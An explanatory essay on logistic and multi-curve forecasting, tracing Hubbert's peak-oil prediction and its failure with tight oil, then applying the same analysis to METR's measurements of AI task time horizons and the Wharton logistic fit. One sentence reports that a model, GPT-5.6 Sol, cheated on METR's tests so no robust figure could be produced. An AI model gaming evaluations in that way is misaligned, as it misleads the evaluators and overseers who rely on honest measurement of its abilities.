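Events after the peak made the forecast look even better. Deming (2023) recounts in *M. King Hubbert and the rise and fall of peak oil theory* how US oil imports rose from 3.2 to 6.2 million barrels a day by 1973. That October, Arab producers stopped exports to the United States, prices quadrupled and drivers queued for petrol. President Jimmy Carter told the nation in 1977 that oil and gas were running out. In 1990 the US National Academy of Sciences called Hubbert's theory a "mathematical proof".

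A correct peak year was much weaker evidence than this, because the date depends so little on the total amount of oil the country will eventually produce. Cavallo calculated that even 350 billion barrels of easily accessible oil would have delayed the peak only until 1982. Production in 1970 could confirm that growth had stopped for the time being, but it could not show what the total would be.

### Ohio and Illinois

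Hubbert's paper contains a case in which a single curve would have failed. To show how production of a finite resource behaves, Hubbert presented the records of two states. Ohio's production began to rise sharply in 1884, peaked three times between 1890 and 1900, with the highest peak in about 1896, and then declined slowly and steadily.

Oil production in Illinois had two widely separated peaks. Glacial deposits cover almost the whole state, so the first explorers, from about 1905, had only a few exposed rocks to guide them. Within about five years they had found most of the oil that could be found this way, and production declined for the next 25 years. Geologists knew all along that the rest of the basin might contain oil. In 1937 companies began to explore it with the seismograph, which records vibrations from small explosions as they return from buried layers of rock. Production reached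 a new peak in 1940, about four times as high as the first by Deming's estimate. Anyone who had fitted a curve to the state's production in 1930 would have concluded that its oil industry was near its end.

Hubbert predicted a third cycle for Illinois. State geologists expected the state to yield about 4 billion barrels in total, and it had produced 1.8 billion by mid-1955. The rest was to come from existing fields, from flooding old fields with water to push out more oil, and from deeper, unexplored rocks. More than half of the oil was still to be produced, so Hubbert inferred that production would rise again. His evidence was geological, and nothing in the falling production of the 1940s pointed to a third rise.

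Deming argues that Illinois, where production peaked more than once, gave reason to doubt the national forecast from the start. If production can have several peaks, a forecaster who sees one cannot know that another will not follow. Hubbert conceded this point in print as early as 1941, and again in 1949 and 1967, yet he drew a single peak for the whole country. Deming says Hubbert assumed without justification that the United States would behave like Ohio, where production had peaked only once, and that any forecast from a single curve had little or no validity. Ohio's own production later broke that pattern, exceeding its 1890s peak in 2019.

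Hubbert's defenders can reply that the paper defines its totals as oil "producible by methods now in use", so oil from a new method doesn't refute the forecast. The paper counts US oil shale separately, as a source of perhaps 1,000 billion barrels. (Oil shale is rock that producers must heat to obtain oil, and is different from the shale they have fractured since 2008.) The forecast included offshore oil, which made up 20 billion of its 150 billion barrels, so Oil & Gas Journal's *World peak oil production still years away* (2011) is wrong to suggest that Hubbert meant only conventional onshore oil.

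Hubbert also considered better recovery techniques. Existing methods recovered only about a third of the oil underground, so a total of 150 billion barrels implied about 450 billion in the rock. Recovering half would have raised the total to 225 billion. Hubbert expected such improvements to come too slowly to shift the peak within 10 or 15 years, and thought they would more probably slow the later decline. Both expectations held up reasonably well until 2008.

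Deming's objection is therefore stronger against the estimate of total recoverable oil than against the forecast of the peak. Someone who predicted in 1908 that Illinois production would soon peak and then decline for decades would have been right, as Hubbert was about the United States in 1970. A new technique takes time to spread, so a forecast for the next ten years can be accurate without allowing for one. An estimate of the recoverable total has to allow for new techniques because it covers all future production, including oil extracted by methods not yet invented.

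This defence makes the forecast less useful, because a forecast limited to the methods of 1956 does not predict how much oil the country will produce, which is what the governments and companies using it wanted to know. Recovery methods were already improving when Hubbert wrote, and this was one reason for adding 20 billion barrels to Weeks's estimate from a few years before. Richard Gonzalez argued in 1957 that improved techniques and new discoveries would make a total of 150 to 200 billion barrels look too low, and cited a figure of 300 billion that the US Department of the Interior considered reasonable.

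### Demand and price

Production can fall because demand falls as well as because a resource runs low, but Hubbert's method accounts only for depletion. Deming cites the geologist Peter McCabe, who argued in 1998 that demand shapes a production curve as much as the available supply does. McCabe's example was Pennsylvania anthracite, a hard coal. Its production closely followed a symmetric Hubbert curve, but output fell because customers switched to other fuels, and much of the coal is still in the ground. The energy analyst Michael Lynch adds that Hubbert admitted he had no underlying reason to use a bell curve.

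Some later forecasters offered a reason to expect a bell-shaped production curve. Jean Laherrère argued that the output of more than 20,000 producers acting at random in the lower 48 states should add up to a bell shape, as many independent random quantities do when summed. Brandt answers that oil producers are not independent, because the same prices and regulations influence all of them.

This influence was strong in the United States. From the 1930s, state agencies, above all the Texas Railroad Commission, limited how much oil companies could produce, to keep supply in line with demand and prices well above costs. These limits led to the spare capacity of 1962. Such limits can also make the linear method's estimates badly wrong. If regulators hold production at 3 billion barrels a year while cumulative production rises from 50 to 100 billion, P/Q falls from 6% to 3%, and a line through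 the two points reaches zero at 150 billion barrels. The method would give that total even if the oil underground were unlimited.

The decline after 1970 is harder to attribute to weak demand. Cavallo reports that US demand for petroleum grew by 7.1% in 1972, when production was already falling, and imports made up the difference. The price rises of 1973 and 1974 gave companies a strong reason to produce more, but output from the 48 states kept falling for the rest of the decade. Depletion of cheaply accessible oil is the more natural explanation, although the example of anthracite shows that a bell-shaped production record alone does not prove depletion.

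The American Physical Society's *Pedagogical Energy Modeling* notes that leaving prices out of the forecast did little harm before the 1973–74 embargo, when prices were steady. Over longer periods, price affects the recoverable total as well as the rate of production. A barrel that costs $60 to extract stays in the ground when oil sells for $30 but becomes worth producing at $100, even without any new discovery.

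## How hydraulic fracturing added new production curves

In 2008 the United States produced about 5.0 million barrels of oil a day, its lowest output since the 1940s. By 2025 production had reached 13.7 million, a record according to the U.S. Energy Information Administration's *United States on track for record crude oil production in 2026* (2026). Most of the added oil came from rock that yielded very little when Hubbert made his forecast in 1956. That oil was therefore missing from the production record and the geologists' estimates of the recoverable total.

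### Why the oil stayed in the rock

Oil forms in fine-grained rock such as shale. In a conventional field, some of it has seeped out over millions of years into more permeable rock, which fluids flow through more easily. This rock is often sandstone, and the oil collects in it beneath a layer that it cannot pass through. A vertical well into the sandstone is enough to produce it. But much of the oil never left the shale, or moved only into neighbouring rock that is almost as impermeable. This is tight oil, which EIA's *How much shale (tight) oil is produced in the United States?* (2016) defines as oil in shale, sandstone and carbonate rock of low permeability.

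Darcy's law gives the rate q at which oil flows into a well:

q = (k · A / μ) · (Δp / L)

Here k is the permeability, A is the area of rock through which the oil enters, μ is the oil's viscosity, and Δp is the pressure difference that drives the flow over a distance L. Peebles (2017), in *Development of Hubbert's Peak Oil Theory and Analysis of its Continued Validity*, recounts that Hubbert's best-known early paper, on groundwater, gave this law a physical basis.

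Shale can easily be 100,000 times less permeable than good reservoir sandstone. A well that would produce 1,000 barrels a day from the sandstone would produce one barrel every 100 days from the shale. Engineers cannot do much about the permeability of the rock as a whole, but they can increase A and reduce L. In hydraulic fracturing, they pump fluid into the well at high enough pressure to crack the rock, and sand in the fluid holds the cracks open. The oil then only has to seep to the nearest crack. In horizontal drilling, they turn the drill sideways and follow the oil-bearing layer for several kilometres.

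Suppose a vertical well with a radius of 10 centimetres passes through a layer of rock 30 metres thick. It touches about 19 square metres of the rock. Now suppose a horizontal well runs through the same layer for 3,000 metres and has 100 fractures, each 200 metres long and 30 metres high. The fractures expose 1.2 million square metres of rock, about 60,000 times as much. They are 30 metres apart, so the oil between them is never more than 15 metres from a fracture. The larger area and the shorter distance can together make up for the rock's low permeability.

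### Old techniques in a new combination

Companies were fracturing wells commercially by 1949, seven years before Hubbert's forecast. In 1957 Hubbert and David Willis published *Mechanics of Hydraulic Fracturing*, which explained how the cracks are oriented. A crack opens in the direction where the surrounding rock presses least. Deep underground, the weight of the rock above usually makes the vertical pressure the greatest, so the crack opens sideways and forms a vertical plane. A vertical well tends to lie within the plane of its own crack. A horizontal well drilled in the direction of least pressure crosses the cracks at right angles, so a crew can make dozens of them along its length.

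For decades companies mainly used fracturing to get more oil and gas out of vertical wells. That gain was part of the steady technical progress that Hubbert said his later fits already included. Horizontal drilling became commercially practical in the 1980s. In the late 1990s Mitchell Energy found a cheap way to fracture the Barnett Shale in Texas for natural gas. Devon Energy bought Mitchell in 2002 and combined the method with horizontal wells. Oil companies then took the combination to the Bakken formation in North Dakota and the Eagle Ford in Texas. Both techniques were in commercial use by the time Hubbert died in 1989, but people may not have expected them to lead to large-scale production of oil directly from shale. Deming writes that such production was inconceivable in Hubbert's lifetime.

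The price of oil mattered too. The main US grade averaged about $14 a barrel in 1998 and about $100 in 2008. In a March 2026 survey that EIA cites, oil executives said new wells in the two main parts of the Permian Basin, in Texas and New Mexico, needed $63 to $69 a barrel to cover their costs. Even with today's methods, few such wells would have covered their costs at 1998 prices. A forecaster would therefore have had to predict both the combination of techniques and an oil price high enough to cover the cost of using it.

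Drilling activity was also a poor predictor of the rise in production. Economics from the Top Down's *US Oil-and-Gas Production* reports that the number of wells drilled each year peaked in the late 1970s and fell in the 2010s, while production was soaring. Production rose because each well yielded more oil.

### Production since 2008

The table compares US production with the reconstructed curve for Hubbert's higher total of 200 billion barrels. All figures are in millions of barrels a day. The tight-oil figures for 2010 and 2024 are from EIA's *Tight oil production in Permian drives growth in onshore U.S. Lower 48* (2025), and the 2015 figure is also from EIA.

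| Year | Reconstructed forecast | Tight oil | Other oil | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 2.8 | – | – | 5.0 |
| 2010 | 2.5 | 0.8 | 4.7 | 5.5 |
| 2015 | 1.9 | 4.9 | 4.5 | 9.4 |
| 2024 | 1.2 | 8.9 | 4.3 | 13.2 |
| 2025 | 1.1 | – | – | 13.7 |

Tight oil production was about 9.0 million barrels a day in early 2025, according to EIA's *Crude Oil and Natural Gas Production from Shale and Tight Formations*. Deming calculates that total production in 2019 was more than six times the value on Hubbert's upper curve and more than 13 times the value on his lower curve. The ratio to the reconstructed upper curve is nearly eight, because that curve falls faster than the one Hubbert drew by hand.

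The table shows that Hubbert's curve was far too low even when tight oil is excluded. In 2024 total production was 12.0 million barrels a day above the curve, and tight oil accounted for about three-quarters of that gap. Production of other oil fell by less than a tenth between 2010 and 2024, while the curve fell by half.

Of the 4.3 million barrels a day of other oil in 2024, about 0.4 million came from Alaska, which the 1956 estimate left out, and 1.8 million from offshore fields, mostly in the deep waters of the Gulf of Mexico. The remaining 2.1 million came from older types of onshore well in the other states, and was by itself well above the forecast of 1.2 million. The forecast was too low partly because a logistic curve makes production fall as fast as it rose. Peebles cites Brandt's finding that across 139 oil-producing regions, the median rate of increase was 7.8% a year and the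 median rate of decline was only 2.6%. Peebles also says that US production without tight oil closely resembles Hubbert's curve, but the curve fitted to it in the thesis totals 219 billion barrels, more than the 200 billion that Hubbert treated as a generous allowance.

Cumulative production passed 200 billion barrels around the beginning of 2010, before tight oil had contributed much. Deming puts it at 239 billion by the end of 2021. Adding the annual figures from EIA's *U.S. Crude Oil Supply & Disposition* for 2022 to 2024, and 13.7 million barrels a day for 2025, brings the total to about 258 billion by the end of 2025.

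Tight oil production doesn't follow a single smooth curve either. EIA reports that production outside the Permian fell when prices were low between 2015 and 2017. It fell by another 15% between 2020 and 2024, while Permian production rose by 45%. A forecaster who fitted a curve to the older shale regions alone could have concluded that tight oil was past its peak.

Estimates of tight-oil production also depend partly on which rock formations are counted. In March 2026 the EIA added four Permian formations to its tight-oil estimates and removed two that it had decided were conventional. This raised its estimate of tight-oil production in 2025 by 0.2 million barrels a day, although total Permian production did not change (EIA, 2026).

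### When production may peak again

EIA's forecasts of the next peak changed a lot during 2026. In January EIA (2026) expected production to stay near its record in 2026 and then fall to 13.3 million barrels a day in 2027. Its April long-term outlook put the peak at 13.62 million in 2027, according to Reuters' *US crude output to fall next decade on sub-$70 Brent price forecast* (2026). In October EIA's *Short-Term Energy Outlook* (2026) forecast 13.9 million for 2026 and 14.3 million for 2027.

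The forecast for 2027 had risen by a million barrels a day in nine months, mainly because of higher oil prices. Fighting in the Middle East had restricted exports through the Strait of Hormuz, and the agency now expected Brent crude, the international benchmark, to average $96 a barrel in 2026, up from $69 in 2025. In the April outlook, Brent stayed below $70 through 2030, and the agency says this is why production declines until the mid-2030s in nearly all its scenarios. As of October, the agency expects production to grow at least through 2027, at prices well above those in most of its April scenarios.

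EIA's *Annual Energy Outlook 2026* (2026) presents its scenarios as projections under stated assumptions, not as predictions. In most of them, the United States produces 12.4 to 12.7 million barrels of oil a day in 2050. Production is 18.7 million in the scenario with 50% more oil from each tight-oil well, larger undiscovered resources and faster technical improvement. It is 6.4 million when the same assumptions are moved 50% in the other direction, even though Brent is above $87 for half of the period. Poorer resources and slower technical progress can therefore cause a steep decline without low prices. None of the scenarios includes a new technique for producing oil from another kind of rock.

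Production may peak soon. The April outlook assumes that companies will run out of their best drilling sites and move to poorer ones. Economics from the Top Down argues that higher output per well cannot offset a continuing decline in drilling forever, but adds that a jump in the oil price would probably set off another drilling boom.

### Adding logistic curves together

After a region has had several peaks, an obvious response is to fit several curves. Peebles credits the petroleum geologist Jean Laherrère with introducing this method for oil in 2000. Yearly production is then the sum of several Hubbert curves:

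P(t) = Σ 2Pi / (1 + cosh(ri(t − ti)))

Curve i has a peak production Pi, reached at time ti, and an early growth rate ri. The function cosh(x) is (eˣ + e⁻ˣ)/2, so it equals 1 at the peak and grows on either side. The area under each curve is 4Pi/ri, the total recoverable oil for that part of the supply. Cumulative production is a sum of ordinary logistic curves. Each curve adds three parameters, so a model with five curves has fifteen.

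Researchers who study technology had been using the same idea. Perrin Meyer's *Bi-Logistic Growth* (1994) fits two logistic curves to one series and distinguishes four patterns. The second curve can start when the first is almost complete, start when the first is about halfway up, start later but grow faster so that both finish together, or start at the same time but grow at a different speed. Meyer, Jason Yung and Jesse Ausubel extended this to any number of curves in 1999 and called it loglet analysis, from "logistic" and "wavelet".

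Loglet analysis describes each curve by its ceiling, its midpoint and the time it takes to go from 10% to 90% of the ceiling, which is ln(81)/r, or about 4.4/r. For the reconstructed Hubbert curve, with r = 6% a year, this is 73 years. To check a curve, the analyst subtracts the other fitted curves from the data and divides the remainder by that curve's ceiling to get a fraction F. If the remainder is logistic, a graph of ln(F/(1 − F)) against time is a straight line with slope r.

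It is harder to decide how much of the total belongs to each curve. The most reliable way is to measure the parts separately, as EIA does by assigning wells to rock formations. Without separate measurements, a forecaster can fit all the curves to the total at once, or fit the first curve, subtract it and fit another to the remainder. With the second method, any error in the first curve carries over into the next. For example, subtracting the reconstructed Hubbert curve from US production in 2024 leaves 12.0 million barrels a day. Attributing all of this to fracturing would overestimate tight oil by about a third.

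Overlapping curves are even harder to separate. The sum of two Hubbert curves with equal height and equal growth rate r has two peaks only if their midpoints are more than about 2.6/r apart, or about 44 years at 6% a year. If they are closer, the total has a single broad peak, and a forecaster with noisy data may not be able to tell whether one process or two produced it.

### Better fits to the past

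Adding a curve can never make the best fit worse, because setting the new curve's height to zero gives the old fit. In practice, the new curve nearly always matches some bump in the data and reduces the error. Peebles fitted several models to US oil production from 1859 to 2016. The sum of squared errors was 14.8 for a single Hubbert curve and 5.6 for two curves, one for conventional oil and one for tight oil. It fell to 2.7 when the conventional curve could also decline at a different rate than it rose.

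Because flexible models always have this advantage, Peebles compared them using a corrected Akaike score, which penalises each parameter and is better when lower. The single curve scored −370, the two symmetric curves −518 and the version with an asymmetric conventional curve −628. Peebles concludes that the last model is the best, but warns that this kind of modelling can overfit.

The two-curve model is a convincing description of the past, since fracturing opened up a separate body of oil. But the score treats the 158 yearly errors as independent. Oil production changes gradually, so a curve that is too low one year is usually too low the next, and the data contain much less information than 158 independent points would. The penalty for adding the second curve is also small, at about six points, compared with an improvement of more than 150 in the fit.

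The much better fit also made little difference to the forecast of total recoverable oil, which was 261 billion barrels with the single curve and 268 billion with the sum of two symmetric curves. The United States has probably produced more than 261 billion barrels already. If EIA's short-term forecast is right, it will pass 268 billion around the end of 2027, with production still near its record.

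### The missing curve

None of these models fitted before 2008 forecast the rise of tight oil, which is their most important test. They contained no curve for tight oil, and analysts could not have derived one from the production record up to 2007. Laherrère's sums of curves for France and Illinois followed two waves of discovery that had already happened, and an analyst of US production could have added a curve for Alaska in the same way.

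Suppose that in 2007 a forecaster had added a future curve that would grow by about 50% a year at first and peak at 9 million barrels a day in 2025. In 2007, that curve would have contributed about 0.03 million barrels a day, or roughly half a percent of US production. A curve twice as high would have contributed about one percent. The forecaster could have fitted the data about equally well with either curve or with neither, but the three forecasts for 2025 would have differed by up to 18 million barrels a day.

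Leaving out such a curve had also seemed particularly safe for the United States. As Peebles explains, a single-curve model assumes that no later wave of exploration will add much oil. Analysts considered this a serious problem mainly for countries where politics or geography had held back exploration, whereas companies in the United States had been exploring with few interruptions for more than a century. They had found most of the large conventional fields, but that was little help in predicting how much oil would come from rock they already knew about but could not yet use profitably.

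A forecast from a sum of curves, like one from a single curve, leaves out production from techniques that have not yet appeared, because it only extends the curves already fitted. Each of these declines after its midpoint, so the total must eventually decline too, however many curves the model has. A forecaster can add a future curve by hand, but the production data cannot supply its date or size.

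Two models of world production show how much depends on that outside information. *A variant of the Hubbert curve for world oil production forecasts* (Maggio and Cacciola, 2009) assumed several different recoverable totals, and its forecast peak ranged from 2009 to 2021. *A global coal production forecast with multi-Hubbert cycle analysis* (Patzek and Croft, 2010) added up Hubbert curves for the world's coal. Its main forecast covered existing coalfields and put the peak at about 2011. It treated regions with large resources but little production history as possible additions. World coal production dipped in the mid-2010s but has since risen to new records.

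The ceiling of a second curve can remain uncertain even after the curve is clearly visible. Peebles took the total for tight oil, 48 billion barrels, from a 2013 EIA assessment. By the end of 2016, companies had produced roughly 8.6 billion barrels of tight oil and were adding about 1.6 billion a year. With a symmetric logistic curve through those figures, production would peak in about 2023 at 7.3 million barrels a day. Tight-oil production was 8.9 million barrels a day in 2024 and slightly higher in early 2025.

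## Logistic fits to AI time horizons and the models that came after

The best-known logistic fit to AI time horizons failed within months, whereas Hubbert's estimate of recoverable oil took about fifty years to fail. Ge, Bastani and Bastani, of the Wharton School, published the fit in February 2026 and put the midpoint in June 2025, which would mean that the fastest growth was already over. By May 2026, METR had measured two models with time horizons far above the curve's implied ceiling.

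The fit was a reply to METR's paper of March 2025. METR's researchers had considered a logistic curve there and decided against it.

### Why METR chose an exponential

Kwa and colleagues fitted linear, hyperbolic and exponential trends to the time horizons of 12 leading models, from GPT-2 to o3. A linear trend adds the same number of minutes every year, and a hyperbolic trend accelerates until it reaches infinity on a particular date. Both fitted poorly, while the exponential reached an R² of at least 0.96 with only two parameters.

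They also considered shapes with more parameters. One was a double exponential:

log(horizon) = a + b · exp(c(t + d))

For small c this is almost an ordinary exponential, so it can match any data that an exponential matches. With only 12 points, Kwa and colleagues expected the extra parameters to fit noise. They objected to the logistic curve for a different reason: its early part looks very like an exponential, and the horizons showed no sign of levelling off, so they thought it "essentially impossible" to predict when or whether growth would stop.

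METR now gives a slightly different reason on its web page, saying that a logistic curve fits poorly because growth has not slowed. The paper's reason is more accurate, because a logistic curve with a high enough ceiling fits steady doubling about as well as an exponential does.

In an exploratory analysis of nine models from 2023 and 2024, the time horizon doubled about every six months, but with the 2024 models alone it doubled about every three. Kwa and colleagues concluded that no extrapolation from so short a series would be robust, so they wrote 66 very short tasks to measure GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 and extend the series back to 2019. The longer series gave a doubling time of 207 days, although o3 was already above the trend line by more than chance would easily explain (p = 0.006). Simply extending the trend gave a horizon of one working month (167 hours) between mid-2028 and mid-2031.

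### A midpoint in June 2025

Ge and colleagues fitted their single logistic curve to 15 leading models, the newest of them GPT-5.1-Codex-Max from November 2025. The curve's midpoint was 6 June 2025. Its mean squared error was 27.4, against 339.9 for METR's exponential, so the logistic curve typically missed by about 5 minutes and the exponential by about 18.

Ge and colleagues acknowledge that these two errors are not comparable. They scored both curves on squared errors in minutes. They had chosen their own curve to minimise those errors, whereas METR had fitted its line to the logarithms of the horizons.

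Refitting an exponential to METR's published horizons by minimizing squared error in minutes lowers its score from 340 to roughly 75, so most of the gap between 340 and the logistic curve's 27 came from the choice of error measure. The logistic curve still fits better, typically missing by 5 minutes rather than 9, but it has an extra parameter, and both scores come from the data used for fitting. Ge and colleagues also list this among their limitations.

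The paper emphasises the date of its logistic curve's midpoint, 6 June 2025, but the midpoint also implies a ceiling at twice the horizon reached on that date. OpenAI's o3, released seven weeks earlier, had a horizon of 94 minutes on METR's original tasks, and xAI's Grok 4, released five weeks after the midpoint, had a horizon of 109 minutes. The horizon at the midpoint was therefore about 100 minutes, which implies a ceiling of about 200 minutes. A logistic curve refitted to METR's published horizons, with the midpoint held at that date, levels off at about 210 minutes. Its mean squared error is 31, close to the published 27.4, so it is probably a good reconstruction of the paper's curve.

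GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, at 173 minutes, had reached about 80% of this ceiling. In the invented series used earlier, data up to 80% of the ceiling were enough to estimate it to within about 12%, but the errors in those data were only 5%. METR's interval for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was much wider, from 81 to 411 minutes. Some of that uncertainty doesn't affect the date of the midpoint, because an unusually easy set of tasks raises every model's horizon, and so the ceiling, by a similar factor. The rest differs from model to model and can change the shape of the curve near the top.

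Anthropic released the next model, Claude Opus 4.5, in the same month as GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, and METR published Opus 4.5's time horizon on 19 December 2025, two months before the Wharton paper. On the same original tasks it was 289 minutes, well above the curve's implied ceiling of 210. This measurement alone could not refute the curve, because its interval of 110 to 1,268 minutes included the ceiling. But when it is added to the data, the fit no longer implies a ceiling, and a plain exponential fits at least as well as a logistic curve that levels off at ten hours.

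Ge and colleagues describe a plateau as a highly plausible alternative to continued exponential growth and say that more data will have to decide between the two. The version for ICML, a machine-learning conference, titled *Position*, aims to show how fragile exponential forecasts are and calls for more rigorous ways of evaluating AI forecasts. This aim is reasonable, and the fit does illustrate the fragility, because the same 15 models are compatible with both a horizon that keeps doubling and one that has almost stopped growing.

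The abstract also makes the stronger claims that the data do not support exponential growth even over shorter periods and that the inflection point has already passed. It attributes to METR the claim that logistic fits put the inflection point far in the future, but Kwa and colleagues gave no such date, having argued that nobody could estimate one.

### Measurements in 2026

METR revised its task suite in January 2026, which complicates the comparison with later models. The table lists horizons for the two versions separately, in minutes. The o3 figure for the original suite is METR's later estimate, which replaced the 2025 paper's figure of 110 minutes.

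| Model | Released | Original suite, 170 tasks | Revised suite, 228 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, first version | March 2023 | 5.4 | 3.5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 56 | 60 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 94 | 121 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 138 | 214 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 289 | 320 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | – | 719 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | – | at least 960 |

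The revision lowered the older models' horizons and raised the newer ones', which made growth look faster. METR thinks the added tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty. The revised suite has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, up from 14. People have been timed completing only five of these, and the lengths of the other 26 are estimates.

A fair test therefore has to convert the Wharton ceiling to the new scale. The revision raised o3's horizon by 29% and GPT-5's by 55%. Raising the 210-minute ceiling by the same percentages gives a range of about 4.5 to 5.5 hours. Claude Opus 4.5's horizon of 320 minutes (5.3 hours) was within that range. Claude Opus 4.6's horizon of almost 12 hours was more than twice the ceiling, and even the lower end of its interval, 5.3 hours, was near the top of the range.

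The 12-hour figure for Claude Opus 4.6 depends a good deal on modelling choices. METR (2026) examined these choices after finding a mistake in its own method. The method penalised steep success curves, which made recent models' curves too shallow and inflated their horizons. Correcting the mistake lowered those horizons by up to 20%. The 12-hour figure includes this correction, but several other defensible choices would lower it further.

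- Without the tasks that are publicly available, the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 falls by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes. Almost all of the difference comes from a few machine-learning research tasks on which it did unusually well. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained the model on any of the public tasks.
- Other reasonable curves relating success to task length lower the horizon by up to 35%. The standard curve assumes that a strong model almost never fails a very short task. Real models occasionally do, and the fit accommodates those failures by becoming shallower, which pushes up the 50% horizon.
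- Errors in the estimated task lengths probably inflate the horizons of the strongest models, because the longest tasks in a noisy list tend to be overestimates. One method puts the correction at about 30%, but METR could not rule out anything from zero to 60%.

The largest of these corrections, 60%, would reduce the horizon to 4.8 hours, which is within the range for the rescaled ceiling. Using that correction, a defender of the Wharton curve could still have argued in March 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 was close to the ceiling and not above it. METR thought that reasonable statistical choices generally give estimates within its published intervals, and that the choice of tasks matters more.

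That defence became much harder to make in May, when METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives its horizon as at least 16 hours, with an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. METR warns that its suite cannot reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, but even the lower end of the interval is well above the rescaled ceiling. Astral Codex Ten discusses an earlier release plotted against the Wharton curve and ranks the fit first among premature forecasts of a slowdown.

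In June METR could not produce a robust figure for GPT-5.6 Sol, which had cheated on the tests. The next measurements came in November and used the longer tasks that METR had added by then. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the time horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

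All of this growth is in work that a program can check. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America. Models also fell short of people at scoring philosophical arguments. A measure of such work could follow a different curve, but Ge and colleagues fitted their curve to the checkable tasks, and it failed on those same tasks.

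### Growth after the supposed midpoint

The growth rate is a second test that depends less on converting between suites. In the reconstructed Wharton curve, the doubling time starts at about 84 days. It doubles to 168 days by the midpoint in June 2025, as it does in any logistic curve, and is over 400 days by late November.

On METR's revised suite, the doubling time did not lengthen after the logistic curve's supposed midpoint. Between the November 2023 version of GPT-4, which had a horizon of 3.6 minutes, and o3, the horizon doubled every 104 days on average, or every 150 days if measured from the first GPT-4. It again doubled every 104 days between GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.6, both released after the supposed midpoint. The GPT-5 figure predates METR's correction, so growth over this later period was probably a little faster.

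However, a doubling time calculated from two models depends heavily on each model's measured horizon. On the private tasks alone, Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of 7 hours 11 minutes, which would make the doubling time after GPT-5 180 days, about what a curve just past its midpoint would produce. Someone who trusted only those tasks could have seen the slowdown that Ge and colleagues described.

Counting doublings avoids part of this problem. After its midpoint, a logistic curve can at most double. GPT-5 came out two months after the supposed midpoint, so no later model should have reached twice its horizon of 214 minutes. Claude Opus 4.6 reached 3.4 times GPT-5's horizon on the full suite and 2.0 times on the private tasks, and Claude Mythos Preview reached at least 4.5 times. By November 2026 the horizon was 40 hours, 11 times GPT-5's, although METR measured it with a different set of tasks.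 That is about three and a half doublings since GPT-5. The reported doubling time of 3.6 months, or about 110 days, was close to the pace before June 2025.

The evidence rules out a midpoint in June 2025 and a ceiling of a few hours, but the horizon could still have a higher ceiling. A logistic curve with a ceiling of several hundred hours would fit the 2026 measurements comfortably and would look exponential for a while longer.

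METR's original exponential did not forecast these models well either. If the horizon had doubled every 207 days from o3's 121 minutes, it would have been about 5.4 hours when Claude Opus 4.6 came out, less than half the measured figure. Ge and colleagues were right that the exponential forecast was fragile, but it turned out to be too slow rather than too fast, as they had warned it would be.

### Four trends with nearly equal fits

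Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, reanalysed the results of METR's revised suite, up to GPT-5.2, with a Bayesian version of item-response theory. Moss jointly estimated the difficulty of each task, the ability of each AI model and the path of ability over time, whereas METR first estimates each model's horizon and then fits a trend to those estimates.

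In this analysis, a task's expected difficulty rises in proportion to the logarithm of the time it takes people, though individual tasks can be easier or harder than their length suggests. A straight-line rise in ability therefore means exponential growth in the time horizon. Moss compared this linear trend with three others: a quadratic trend, which accelerates; a power law, which can accelerate or slow down; and a saturating trend, which is an S-curve with a ceiling on ability.

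Moss compared the four fits by leaving out observations and checking how well each fit predicted them. The scores differed by at most about six points, and Moss treats the fits as equally good. But their forecasts for a one-month time horizon, at 50% success, were very different.

| Trend in ability | Parameters | Average date for one month | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 2 | September 2028 | March 2028 to May 2029 |
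| Quadratic | 3 | November 2027 | March 2027 to October 2028 |
| Power law | 3 | January 2028 | May 2027 to January 2029 |
| Saturating | 4 | almost never | – |

The three curves without a ceiling give dates for a one-month horizon that differ by only ten months, but the gap is wider for longer horizons. For a horizon of 125 years, a milestone some forecasters use for the full automation of coding, the average date is July 2032 with the linear trend and December 2029 with the quadratic one.

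Unlike the Wharton curve, Moss's saturating curve puts its ceiling on ability, which corresponds to the logarithm of the horizon, so it is an S-curve in doublings rather than hours. An S-curve is nearly straight around its midpoint, so the middle of such a curve can fit two or three years of steady doubling as well as a straight line does, even though the curve then levels off before the horizon reaches a month.

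Moss acknowledges that with fits this close, the forecast depends mostly on the forecaster's prior beliefs about each shape. Moss also tried a trend that reaches infinity on a specific date, but the data hardly changed the range of dates assumed at the start. The fitted power law accelerates, which counts against growth that slows gradually without a ceiling. Moss warns that all the intervals are too narrow because the analysis treats the human times as exact.

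A METR researcher replied that the data go back to 2019 and that the more curved shapes would probably fit the earlier models badly. Moss then refitted all four shapes to the full series. Their scores were even closer, within about three points, but every smooth curve fit poorly around a visible bend before Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which came out in June 2024.

Korenblit fitted two straight segments and found a bend in early 2024, after which ability rose more than seven times as fast. In a comparison with a single straight line, the two-segment fit received 64% of the weight, which Korenblit calls a lean and not a clear win. The bend comes some months before the first reasoning model, although METR measured few models released between the two.

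Part of the bend may come from using task length to measure ability. The record horizon rose from about 4 minutes to about half an hour during this period, and Nguyen and Fithian found that difficulty barely increases with task length in that range. A modest gain in ability could therefore have looked like rapid growth on METR's chart. This cannot explain the growth since then, because difficulty rises steadily again above 30 minutes. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential trend.

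The date when the horizon reaches one month will help test Moss's four curves. Two more doublings from a 40-hour working week would bring the horizon close to METR's working month of 167 hours. At 3.6 months per doubling, that would happen around the middle of 2027. This date is within the intervals for the quadratic trend and the power law, but before the interval for the linear trend. If the horizon is still below a month at the end of 2029, only the saturating curve will be consistent with the result.

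## When the ceiling belongs to the test

A test score can't rise above full marks, even if the models keep getting better. A logistic curve fitted to such scores can have the right midpoint and ceiling and still contain no information about the limits of AI.

### A test with 100 questions

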